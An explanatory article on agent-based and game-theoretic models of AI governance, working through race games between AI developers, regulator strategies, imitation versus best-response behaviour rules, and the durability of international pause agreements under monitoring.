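# Agent-based models of AI governance: simulating developers, regulators and the public to compare policies

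## What an agent-based model is and why it is used for AI policy

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many actors that make their own decisions and respond to one another. An actor can be a household, a driver or a bank. In models of AI policy, it can be a company that develops AI systems, a regulator or a user. The modeller specifies how each actor decides, then runs the simulation and records what happens to the group as a whole. Economists began simulating individual households and firms in the late 1950s. The method has since become the normal way to model road traffic and a common way to model epidemics. Researchers in AI governance, the study of the laws, standards and company policies that steer AI development, use it to compare policies before any government adopts them.

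The term "agent-based model" predates today's AI agents and has little to do with them. Most simulated actors follow a few lines of ordinary code, though some recent simulations use a large language model to make the decisions.

### The parts of a model

*Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer's survey of about sixty years of such work, describes the usual components of an agent-based model. Each actor in the model has its own state, such as money, customers or a record of past fines, and a behaviour rule that determines what it does next based on what it observes. A rule can be as loose as "seek greater utility" or as narrow as "lower prices by 5% if inventory exceeds target levels". The modeller also sets the order in which actors move and chooses an outcome to measure. The model normally has no equation for the overall outcome, such as how unsafe the industry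 will be, so the computer calculates it by adding up what the actors did.

What happens in an agent-based model depends heavily on what each actor can see. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the market around AI benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their systems. It divides information into public facts such as published scores, private facts such as a company's own strategy, and a ground truth that no actor can see, which includes how capable each system really is. The simulated regulator has to work from public signals and reported incidents, much as a real one does.

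The order of events in a model can change its results, as a well-known example shows. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed actors on a grid and had them play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better by cooperating. Cooperation held up surprisingly well, in shifting patterns across the grid, but all the actors moved at the same instant. Axtell and Farmer recount that a year later Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance showed that any departure from this simultaneous timing broke the patterns and eliminated most of the cooperation.

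### A worked example

Suppose two developers, A and B, share 100 users equally. In each round a developer either tests its new system carefully or rushes it out. The rules are these:

- A developer that paid a fine in the last round tests carefully. Otherwise, if its rival gained users, it copies what the rival did. Otherwise it carries on as before.
- Users can see new features but cannot see testing. When only one developer rushes, it ships features sooner and ten users move to it.
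- The regulator can see how many users each developer has. It inspects the larger developer and fines it if it rushed. When the two are the same size, it inspects neither.

Developers move first, then users, then the regulator. The outcome to measure is the share of releases that developers rushed.

Suppose A starts by rushing and B by testing. Ten users notice A's newer features and switch from B, leaving A with 60 users and B with 40. The regulator inspects A because it is now larger, and fines it. At the end of the round, the modeller records that one of the two releases was rushed. Later rounds follow the same rules.

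| Round | A | B | Users of A and B after moving | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rushes | tests | 60 and 40 | fines A |
| 2 | tests | rushes | 50 and 50 | inspects nobody |
| 3 | rushes | rushes | 50 and 50 | inspects nobody |
| 4 onward | rushes | rushes | 50 and 50 | inspects nobody |

From the third round on, both developers rush every release, and the regulator never inspects anyone again. The sensible-sounding policy of watching the market leader fails here because the fine makes A slow down, ten users then go back to B, and the market is evenly split, so there is no leader to inspect.

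### Why known rules can still surprise

That example is small enough to work through on paper. With hundreds of actors, the modeller still knows every rule but can no longer work out by hand how the actors will affect one another by following them.

The classic demonstration is Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell proposed in 1996. Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape*, an online textbook chapter, rebuilds it. The program scatters 400 actors over a grid whose cells hold up to four units of sugar, with two rich regions. It randomly gives each actor a starting stock of 5 to 25 units, a need to burn 1 to 4 units per step, and a vision range of 1 to 6 cells. At each step, the actors move one at a time in random order. Each actor looks in the four compass directions, moves to the free cell with the most sugar, takes all of it, and burns the amount it needs. If its stock drops below zero,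 it starves and is removed. Then each cell grows back one unit. The grid can't feed all 400 actors, so the population falls, quickly and then slowly, and levels off at around 250.

Wealth becomes unequal in a version where actors also have limited lifespans. Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality* reports a median stock of about 20 units, with three quarters of the actors holding less than about 40 and the richest more than 150. No rule mentions rich or poor, and the program assigned eyesight and appetite evenly across their ranges. But actors that see further reach the good cells sooner, actors that consume less keep more of what they find, and both advantages add up with each step. The chapter rightly does not claim that this explains inequality in real countries, since different causes can produce a similar distribution.

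### Equilibrium models, system dynamics and evolutionary game theory

An economist might instead study the two developers with an equilibrium model. It solves for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that nobody would want to change alone. If developers care about users, both rushing is an equilibrium, because a developer that slowed down alone would lose ten users. If the fine also costs more than ten users are worth, both testing is an equilibrium too, because a developer that rushed alone would become the larger one and pay the fine. The model doesn't show which equilibrium to expect. In the simulation, the outcome depends on the starting point. If one developer is rushing at the outset, both end up rushing, and if neither is, the rushing never begins.

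Epstein (2006) writes in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science* that proving a state is a Nash equilibrium arguably explains why it persists, but not how anyone got there. Axtell and Farmer describe models with several equilibria in which theorists can prove that only the good ones survive in the end, while simulations of the same models stay in bad ones for longer than a human lifetime. A regulator with a few years to act would care more about the simulation. Equilibrium analysis is more general, though, because a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, whereas one simulation run shows only the result of a particular set of rules and starting conditions.

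System dynamics models track totals and the flows between them instead of individual actors. A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built such a model of pausing AI. It represents AI capability as a single quantity between 0 and 1, where 1 means full artificial general intelligence. Capability speeds its own growth and causes public harm. Harm increases grievance, grievance increases regulation, and regulation slows capability. In a small companion model, growth levels off only if the gap between capability and the restraints on it turns into new restraint faster than capability accelerates. If the two rates are equal, growth is linear, and if restraint is slower, growth is exponential. This is useful for thinking about speed and delay, but the main model has no separate companies, so researchers can't use it to test whether fining the market leader works differently from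 fining a laggard.

Evolutionary game theory is closer to agent-based modelling, and the boundary between the two is blurry. It studies how strategies spread in a population when successful ones are copied, so, as *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026) explains, it doesn't need to assume that all the players solve for an equilibrium at once. For an infinite population, the standard tool is the replicator equation, dx/dt = x(f − f̄), where x is the share of the population using a strategy, f is that strategy's payoff (a number measuring how well an actor does), and f̄ is the average payoff. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above average.

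Finite populations can behave differently from the infinite ones that the replicator equation assumes. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) gives the example of a version of rock-paper-scissors. If exactly a third of the population starts with each strategy, the shares never change under the replicator equation. In a finite population, random fluctuations shift the shares until eventually only one strategy survives, and which one survives is a matter of chance. Mathematical analysis is often enough when finite size is the only complication, but simulation becomes essential when the model also includes other realistic features, such as frequent random changes of strategy.

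In practice, researchers often simulate these populations actor by actor. *Making an Example* (2020) gives 100 actors random strategies and has each play all the others. An actor then compares itself with another, and the more the other earns, the more likely the actor is to copy its strategy. Occasionally, an actor picks a strategy at random. This is an agent-based model, though a simple one, with interchangeable actors and few choices. The race game, in which developers choose between slower safe work and faster unsafe work as they compete for a prize, comes from this tradition.

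### The case for simulating AI policy, and the basic objection

The best argument for using agent-based models in AI policy is probably the shortage of past cases. Axtell and Farmer note that these models became the tool of choice for COVID-19 because nothing comparable had happened recently, which left statistical methods little to work with. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, describes a similar problem in AI regulation, where the legal frameworks are too new and the data too fragmented for the kind of study that education researchers can do. Trying out rules on deployed systems could also do real damage. The comparison with COVID-19 is limited, however, because epidemiologists can measure who meets whom and how often infection passes between them, while it is much harder to find out how much of its lead an AI company would give up for another month of testing.

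Another reason to use agent-based models is that companies adapt to rules. A company facing a new rule may split a product into parts that each fall below the legal threshold, move work to another country, or shift the risk onto its customers. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that rules which sort AI systems into fixed risk classes miss such responses, and that simulation lets governments look for them without real-world consequences. The argument rests more on analogy than on evidence about AI firms, since Paz's empirical work concerns students dropping out of engineering degrees. Still, a forecast that extrapolates from how companies behaved before a rule existed will miss how they respond to it.

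Dave and colleagues add that formal game theory becomes intractable as the actors become more varied and the feedback between them increases. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out that regulators also have to anticipate effects they have not yet had time to observe, because the computing power used to train leading AI systems has doubled every five to ten months.

The basic objection is that the modeller chooses the rules. In the worked example, a fined developer tests carefully in the next round. If the rule had been to pay the fine and carry on, the regulator would have fined A in every round without changing its behaviour. A critic can fairly say that the assumptions already contained the conclusion. Dave and colleagues concede something like this about their main result, a gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction, which the structure of their model partly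 defines.

Defenders of agent-based models can reply that anyone who claims companies will "just game" a regulation has also assumed a behaviour rule, without writing it down where others can change it. That seems right, but neither writing a rule down nor matching reality well makes the rule true. For Epstein, rules that reproduce a pattern are only a candidate explanation of it. His example is a mathematical procedure that draws a very lifelike fern by placing the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how ferns grow. Where several sets of rules fit equally well, Epstein would choose between them by studying individual behaviour, perhaps in a psychology laboratory. This would be hard to do with executives of the leading AI companies, because there are few of them and they are unlikely to volunteer.

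### What a model is for, and how to check it

The seriousness of the objection depends on the model's purpose. A model meant to predict must correctly predict facts that the modeller did not know when building it. Fitting old data is too easy a test, because the modeller can keep adjusting the model until it fits.

A model meant to explain a real pattern needs rules that are plausible on independent grounds, and it should preferably reproduce several known patterns at once. The economist Thomas Schelling's segregation model shows why matching one pattern is not enough. Its simulated households are content when at least three of their eight neighbours share their colour, yet the neighbourhoods still separate sharply. This proves that segregation does not require strong prejudice. Axtell and Farmer compare the simulated map with one of Buffalo, New York, and note a rough similarity, but that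 similarity does not show what caused segregation in Buffalo.

Many modellers of AI policy aim for something less ambitious than prediction. Dave and colleagues call their simulation a "hypothesis generator rather than a predictor", and Paz also values such models for something other than prediction. A hypothesis needs less support at the start than a prediction does, but the result should appear under more than one setting of the model, and somebody should be able to test it outside the model.

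Researchers defend a model partly by calibrating it, which means setting its numbers so that its output matches known data. Axtell and Farmer judge that calibrating the behaviour of individual actors, as opposed to matching totals, is still at an early stage even in economics. Researchers also validate a model by checking it against evidence that was not used to build it. Finally, they repeat a simulation with many random seeds and report the spread of results. A random seed is the number that fixes all the chance events in a run, so the same starting conditions and seed always give the same run.

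Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs or rules to see how much the conclusions change. In the worked example, the market ends up the same if twenty users move instead of ten. If the regulator inspects before the users move, both developers still end up rushing permanently, but one round later. If the regulator instead picks a developer at random to inspect whenever the two are the same size, the standstill never forms, and over a long run the developers rush about 60 per cent of their releases instead of all of them.

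## Developers: the choice between speed and safety

The developers in the worked example rushed to win users. In the race game, developers have a larger reason to rush, because the first to finish wins a prize. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built the game in *To regulate or not* to work out when developers would neglect safety if left alone, and therefore when a regulator should step in.

### The rules of the race

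Two developers work through W rounds of development. The first to finish wins a prize B, which stands for supremacy in some field of AI, and if they finish together they split it. In each round, the developers also share a smaller sum b from sales of intermediate products, in proportion to their speed.

In every round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and moves it forward one step. Unsafe work avoids that cost and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1, so a developer that always works unsafely needs only W/s rounds to finish the race. That developer also has a probability p of a setback that destroys everything it has earned. A developer that works unsafely half the time runs half that risk. Each unsafe round also has a probability q of being discovered, in which case the developer sells nothing that round but keeps its place in the race and can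 still win the prize.

Han and colleagues give each developer one of three strategies. Some developers always work safely, some always work unsafely, and the rest, called matchers here, start safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. A developer keeps its strategy for a whole race. Afterwards it may switch, usually by the imitation rule, under which developers tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally at random. Han and colleagues measure how much of the time a population of 100 developers spends on each strategy.

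### A short race

In the main short-race runs, W is 100, B is 10,000, b is 4 and c is 1. The prize is then worth 100 per round, so sales and safety costs hardly matter and can be left out of the algebra. Han and colleagues score developers by earnings per round. An unsafe developer finishes in W/s rounds, so a prize it wins alone is worth sB/W per round, before allowing for the risk of a setback. In units of B/W, the payoffs are:

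| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer earns | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Matchers do not change the outcome here. They behave safely against a safe rival, and against an unsafe one they fall behind in the first round, never catch up and so do not win the prize.

Two developers earn 1/2 each if both are safe and (1 − p)s/2 each if both are unsafe. They earn more by both being safe when 1 > (1 − p)s, which rearranges to p > 1 − 1/s.

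Imitation depends instead on which developers earn more when the strategies meet. Suppose half the population is safe and half unsafe. A safe developer earns 1/2 against a safe one and 0 against an unsafe one, for an average of 1/4. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p)s against a safe one and (1 − p)s/2 against an unsafe one, for an average of 3(1 − p)s/4. The safe developer earns more if p > 1 − 1/(3s), and game theorists then call safety risk-dominant. In a large population, a single safe developer is then more likely to convert an unsafe population than a single unsafe developer is to convert a safe one.

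With s = 1.5 the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, and they mark off three zones. One value of p from each shows what happens:

| p | Two safe developers earn | Unsafe against safe earns | Two unsafe developers earn | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Innovation: unsafe work spreads and pays everyone more |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Dilemma: unsafe work spreads and pays everyone less |
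| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 | Compliance: safe work spreads and pays everyone more |

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation against unsafe work helps only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone developers already work safely, and in the innovation zone regulation would stop them from taking a risk that benefits developers on average. This average excludes harm to anyone else.

It is less clear what the regulation would consist of. The chance of being found out, q, appears in neither threshold, because an exposed developer loses only one round's sales, which are trivial next to the prize. Han and colleagues also tried a penalty of several rounds' sales, and the short-race results stayed the same. So the game's only form of regulation has no effect in the zone where they recommend regulating. A useful rule would have to reduce the speed advantage or take away the prize. Gan (2026),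 in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes a similar complaint about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each lab gains as much from going faster as it would without the accord.

The innovation zone also depends on measuring developers' payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones but get it sooner, so a prize that arrives 1.5 times as fast counts as 1.5 times as valuable. This makes sense if the winner can move straight on to another race of the same kind, but much less sense if the prize comes only once. If the payoffs counted the prize itself, s would drop out of the table, everyone would be better off safe at any p above zero, and imitation would favour safety only at p above 0.67.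 The innovation zone would disappear, along with the warning that regulating a short race can do damage, and the dilemma zone would grow.

### A long race

When W is a million, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers earn their income mainly from sales. Without inspections, two safe developers now earn b/2 − c = 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each, so both earn more by working unsafely until p reaches 0.5. In general, safe work earns more when p > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − q²)). This condition no longer depends on speed, but it now depends on q, the chance of being found out.

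Matchers now make a difference, because a matcher that meets an unsafe rival loses out for only one round in many thousands and then keeps up, while two matchers both benefit from working safely. Matchers therefore hold their own against unsafe developers once p exceeds 0.25, whereas developers that are always safe need p above 0.64. When p is between 0.25 and 0.5, the population settles on safe work, although its members would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in this range, the opposite of their conclusion for the short race.

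That recommendation depends partly on an odd assumption in the payoffs. They include the risk of a setback for developers that are always unsafe but not for matchers, even though a matcher facing an unsafe rival works unsafely in every round after the first. If matchers ran the same risk, their threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, the point at which unsafe work stops being worthwhile, and the gap would close. Han and colleagues reach the same threshold in a variant where a setback also wipes out the rival's earnings.

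Part of the result still holds with inspections. If inspectors catch half of all unsafe rounds, always-safe developers beat always-unsafe ones at any level of p, yet when p is below 0.33, developers would still earn more if they all worked unsafely. This doesn't depend on matchers. It is a fairly ordinary case of over-enforcement, if developers' earnings are the right thing to maximise.

### Developers who watch each other

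Real developers change strategy during a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a version of the game online, in pairs. The payoffs per round were those of the race game with b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no inspections. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever had advanced furthest won 100 units. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability that grew with their share of unsafe rounds, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

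The 60% and 90% groups fall on either side of the short-race threshold of 0.78. This comparison is rough, because the experimental race stopped at a random time instead of at a finishing line. But Fernández Domingos and Han also solved an evolutionary model of the experiment, and its equilibrium also switches from starting unsafely at 60% to starting safely at 90%. The two groups of participants did not behave significantly differently, and their general appetite for risk, which the researchers had measured beforehand, did not predict what they did.

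A rival's last move did predict whether a participant would make an unsafe one. For a participant who was level in the race and had worked safely in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made one. This gives some support to the matcher as a description of how people behave. The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. That effect is statistically significant only when the analysis accounts for first-round choices (p = 0.048 with them, p = 0.113 without). Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned either analysis in advance, and they caution against reading the associations as causal. The participants were also online recruits playing for small sums, not people running AI companies.

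Still, a result that depends on developers noticing whether p is 0.6 or 0.9 seems unreliable. The evolutionary model fitted the data best when payoffs had very little influence on which strategies spread, and in that setting the boundaries between zones are less sharp.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, replace the two fixed choices with a range of speeds. Two firms can each change speed at any moment, anywhere from a full stop to a maximum, and each can see how far the other has progressed. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the wider that gap, the higher the risk can climb.

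Fudenberg and Koh also find three regions, depending on the level of hazard. Of racing flat out and mutual restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, only restraint is when it is high, and both are in between. Under restraint, a leader stops until safety knowledge or its rival catches up, while a firm that has fallen behind advances to draw level. Faster safety research favours restraint but does not rule out the racing equilibrium, even when it moves almost as fast as the firms can.

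If restraint in the middle region can sustain itself once both firms expect it, a government may only have to make that expectation credible. That may not be enough in most of the dilemma zone, where a developer gains by defecting from a population that is entirely safe. The race game has a narrow strip like Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. With s = 1.5 and p between 0.67 and 0.78, a lone developer would lose by cutting corners among safe rivals, but random switches of strategy eventually tip the population into unsafe work.

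This kind of restraint depends on each firm being able to see what its rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can conceal new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. They take this as an argument for transparency about what companies have developed internally.

### Unequal developers and unknown risks

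Every developer in the race game has the same speed, costs and p. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) lets developers differ in how much they want to win. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but if any player loosens them past a critical level, which nobody knows in advance, all players suffer a catastrophe.

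In Polborn's model, the danger depends only on the least restrained player. Anyone more careful gives up strength without making the world safer, so the more careful players relax until everyone is at the same level. How lax that level has to be depends on the player who most wants to win. Persuading most of the industry to care more about safety therefore achieves nothing if the most reckless player doesn't change. The players can settle on less than maximum recklessness, but everyone choosing the maximum is always an equilibrium too.

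Polborn's players at least know the odds, and developers in the race game effectively do too. Their payoffs already include p as an average, so imitation works as if they had watched many races and seen how often setbacks occurred. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, developers would have no such record. If the true p were 0.85 but developers acted as though it were 0.7, a race in the compliance zone would unfold like one in the dilemma zone. Regulators would have the same problem, because they need to know both p and s to tell which zone they are in.

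Polborn is scathing about precise estimates of this sort. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly would have halted work on the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the earth had exceeded about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn points out that the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. In 1954, the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with dry fuel yielded two and a half times what its designers had calculated, because they had misjudged how one of the isotopes in the fuel would behave.

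### When everyone bears the loss

In the basic race game, a setback hurts only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which it destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings, and the thresholds for short races did not change. But this is a weak test, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has earned almost nothing for the setback to destroy. The test would be stronger if developers could lose something they had before the race, such as an existing business or their lives.

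Equilibrium models suggest that even a loss of that size may not make everyone careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when firms invest in artificial general intelligence (AGI) and describes a "suicide region" in which competition drives them to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. A firm that expects its rival to go ahead faces much of the catastrophic risk whether it races or not, so that part of the risk gives it no reason to hold back. In the same model, well-designed liability deters unsafe deployment because it falls on the individual firm.

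### More developers, with more resources

In the race game, safety is harder to sustain with more developers. The value of p above which everyone is better off safe stays at 1 − 1/s, but imitation favours safety only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(N·Hₙ·s), where N is the number of developers in a race and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With s = 1.5, this second threshold rises from 0.78 for two developers to 0.94 for five. One unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

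Gan reaches a similar conclusion about AI labs for a different reason. Each lab considers only its own share of the catastrophic risk that its speed creates, and that share shrinks as the number of labs grows. In Polborn's model, by contrast, recklessness is worst with two competitors and falls as more join, because extra strength improves a player's odds of winning without guaranteeing a win, and it helps less when there are many rivals. But the equilibrium condition implies that a third competitor makes matters worse, as in the other models, if the keenest player values winning more than avoiding catastrophe. So whether a merger between AI companies would make the race safer depends on how decisive a small lead is and how badly the keenest competitor wants to win, and both are hard to measure.

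Polborn has since worked on a model with the opposite result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in disaster but delays its arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

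Firms also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The effect of resources on risk changes sign at the same critical number of firms. Giving every firm more computing power, for example, always brings AGI closer, but it makes AGI less likely to end in disaster once it arrives if there are few firms, and more likely if there are many. When there are few, they can use the extra computing power to do more safety work as well as move faster. A plausible explanation is that firms that expect to gain from AGI want to survive to benefit from it, while firms that race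 only because others do put the extra resources into winning.

This matters for proposals to limit AI companies' access to computing power. The race game has no budgets, and its closest equivalent to such a limit is a smaller speed advantage, which always helps. Cutting s from 1.5 to 1.2, for example, lowers the thresholds from 0.33 and 0.78 to 0.17 and 0.72. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result means that a limit could backfire in a concentrated industry by leaving a few firms too poor to pay for safety. Dziuda favours combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain. To act on this, though, a government would need to know whether its industry is above or below the critical number, which depends on whether firms privately expect AGI to be good for them.

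A firm could also try to slow the race by slowing down first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to caution can lead rivals to slow down too. Gan also finds that rivals slow down, but only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Under a common rule, they take 69 months.

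### When the racers are countries

A rule that binds every developer in one country still leaves rivals abroad free to race. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, and asks how long they could keep an agreement to pause. In the main example, a country's payoff is 3.2 if it advances in secret while the other pauses, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both race.

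Monitoring can change that if it catches enough cheating in time. A country caught in time gets only the racing payoff of 1.0. If the chance of this is z, cheating is worth 1.0z + 3.2(1 − z), which falls to 2.5, the payoff from pausing together, when z is about 32%. The other country must discover the cheating before the cheat has caught up, so the less time it has, the more intensively it must monitor. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing together instead of racing. At the assumed cost, this limits monitoring to 0.056 expected discoveries per month of cheating.

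But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, and Gan assumes that it doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (discoveries per month) | Worth paying for? |
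|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, though still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost no agreement would work even at the start. The race game assumes equal developers, so it represents a difficult case for a treaty.

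The dates deserve little weight because they are sensitive to the assumed risks and to the value that countries place on survival and control, which Gan chose without evidence. The main example uses milder risks than the scenario behind the rest of the calibration, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With that scenario's figures, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the follower knows the leader would rather tolerate cheating than resume the race.

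In every variant where a country has any time to respond, that time shrinks as the pause goes on. This follows from the assumption that computing power keeps growing. A treaty that froze the stock of chips as well as the research would therefore stop the response time from shrinking, provided that inspectors could find the chips.

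## Behaviour rules: how simulated actors change what they do

The dilemma zone of the race game lies between two thresholds. The lower threshold, 1 − 1/s, depends only on the payoffs, and above it developers earn more if they all work safely. The upper threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), also depends on a behaviour rule, because it is the point at which developers who imitate each other stop drifting into unsafe work. A different rule can move the upper threshold even if the payoffs stay the same.

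Under most hand-written rules, an actor copies others who earn more, chooses the best reply to what others are doing, acts when some quantity crosses a fixed threshold, or learns from its own results.

### Imitation

Han and colleagues use the standard imitation rule. The computer picks a developer, A, and another developer, B, for comparison. A then copies B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

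where the payoff difference is what B earns minus what A earns. If they earn the same, the probability is one half. It rises towards 1 as B pulls ahead and falls towards 0 as B drops behind, but it never quite reaches either, so developers sometimes copy a rival that earns less.

The intensity of selection, β, sets how much payoffs affect copying. At β = 0, A copies its rival 50% of the time, whatever the payoffs. At β = 0.1, the value in the main runs of the race game, A copies a rival that earns 10 more per round 73% of the time, and one that earns 50 more 99% of the time. At β = 0.01, A copies the rival that earns 10 more only 52% of the time. These percentages depend on the units of the payoffs, since multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. A value of β taken from another model therefore means little unless the payoffs are of similar size.

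Imitation can't introduce a strategy that nobody uses. If actors only imitate each other, a finite population eventually settles on one strategy and stays there. Modellers therefore add occasional random changes, which can stand for experiments, mistakes or a new chief executive. Han and colleagues assume that these changes are so rare that each new strategy either spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next one appears. The population then moves between states in which all actors use the same strategy, and the model's result is the share of time it spends in each state. To calculate this, a researcher only needs to know, for each pair of strategies, the chance that one spreads from a single actor to a whole population using the other.

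### Why imitation selects the risk-dominant strategy

Suppose one safe developer appears among 99 unsafe ones. To take over, safe developers must grow in number from 1 to 100, passing through every mix on the way. At each mix, the odds that their number next goes up instead of down are exp(β × payoff difference), where the difference is now the average safe payoff minus the average unsafe payoff. An unsafe newcomer among 99 safe developers has to pass through the same mixes in the opposite direction. Multiplying the odds along the whole path compares the two newcomers' chances:

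chance for the safe newcomer / chance for the unsafe newcomer = exp(β × sum of the payoff differences over all mixes).

Payoffs change linearly with the mix of strategies, so the average payoff difference over the whole path equals the difference at the halfway point. The strategy that earns more in an evenly split population is therefore more likely to take over, and the population spends most of its time playing it. This strategy is called risk-dominant because it is the better choice for a player who has no idea what a rival will do and treats both possibilities as equally likely.

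The calculation depends on how well each strategy does while the population shifts from one uniform state to the other, and does not compare the two uniform states. Developers can therefore end up working unsafely even if they would all be better off working safely.

### Best response

Under a best-response rule, a developer picks the choice with the highest payoff given what others are currently doing. It needs to know its own payoffs, including the chance p of a setback, but not anyone else's.

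Suppose developers in a short race can only be always safe or always unsafe. Unsafe work is then the best reply to an unsafe rival, because a safe developer would lose the race and earn almost nothing. Against a safe rival, safe work earns half the prize per round and unsafe work earns (1 − p)s times the prize per round, so safe work is the best reply when p exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), which is 0.67 for s = 1.5.

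Han and colleagues do not compare imitation with best response, so the following comparison is an original calculation from their payoffs, for 100 developers with s = 1.5 and p = 0.7. The prize is worth 100 per round, so two safe developers who meet earn 50 each and two unsafe ones earn 22.5 each. When a safe and an unsafe developer meet, the unsafe one earns 45 and the safe one earns nothing.

If each developer chooses the best response to what the others do, a group that starts all safe or all unsafe stays that way. Cutting corners in an all-safe group would lower a developer's payoff by 5, and a lone safe developer in an unsafe group would earn nothing. From a mixed start, working safely gives a higher payoff only if at least roughly 82% of developers already do so.

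Imitators end up unsafe from either starting point. In an evenly split population, safe developers get a payoff of about 25 and unsafe ones about 34, so unsafe work is risk-dominant. With β = 0.1, the population spends practically all its time in the unsafe state. Even with β = 0.001, where payoffs barely matter, it spends 71% of its time there.

| Rule | If all start safe | If all start unsafe | What would make an unsafe industry safe |
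|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | They stay safe | They stay unsafe | A temporary push that gets about 82% of developers working safely |
| Imitation with rare random changes | They eventually turn unsafe | They stay unsafe | A lasting change in payoffs, such as cutting the speed advantage from 50% to about 11% |

A government that assumed developers were best responders could enforce safety for a few years and then withdraw, but if it assumed they were imitators, it would expect the industry to return to unsafe practices once enforcement ended.

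How long a safe industry would take to slide back depends heavily on β. With β = 0.1, an unsafe newcomer among 99 safe developers earns about 4.5 less than they do, but a safe developer that compares itself with the newcomer still copies it 39% of the time. Such errors can accumulate, and about one unsafe newcomer in 700 ends up being copied by the whole industry. If ten developers a year tried cutting corners, one at a time, that would take around 70 years on average. With β = 1, the chance per newcomer is below one in a million billion. The formula still gives an unsafe industry in the long run, but the change would take longer than any real industry would last.

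Best responders who make occasional mistakes would also be mostly unsafe in the very long run. Nearly a fifth of them would have to make a mistake in the same round to turn a safe population unsafe, whereas more than four fifths would have to do so to turn it back. The two rules therefore differ less in their long-run outcomes than in how easily chance can move the population. A modeller who reports only the long-run shares leaves out this second difference, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

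### Fixed thresholds

The best responders in this example act as if they followed a rule to work safely when at least about 82% of the others do. But this threshold changes with the payoffs. If p rises to 0.8, it falls to 43%, and if p falls to 0.6, no share of safe rivals is high enough. Developers with a fixed threshold would not respond to such changes, so a modeller who used them to test a new liability law would find no effect unless the threshold was also changed by hand.

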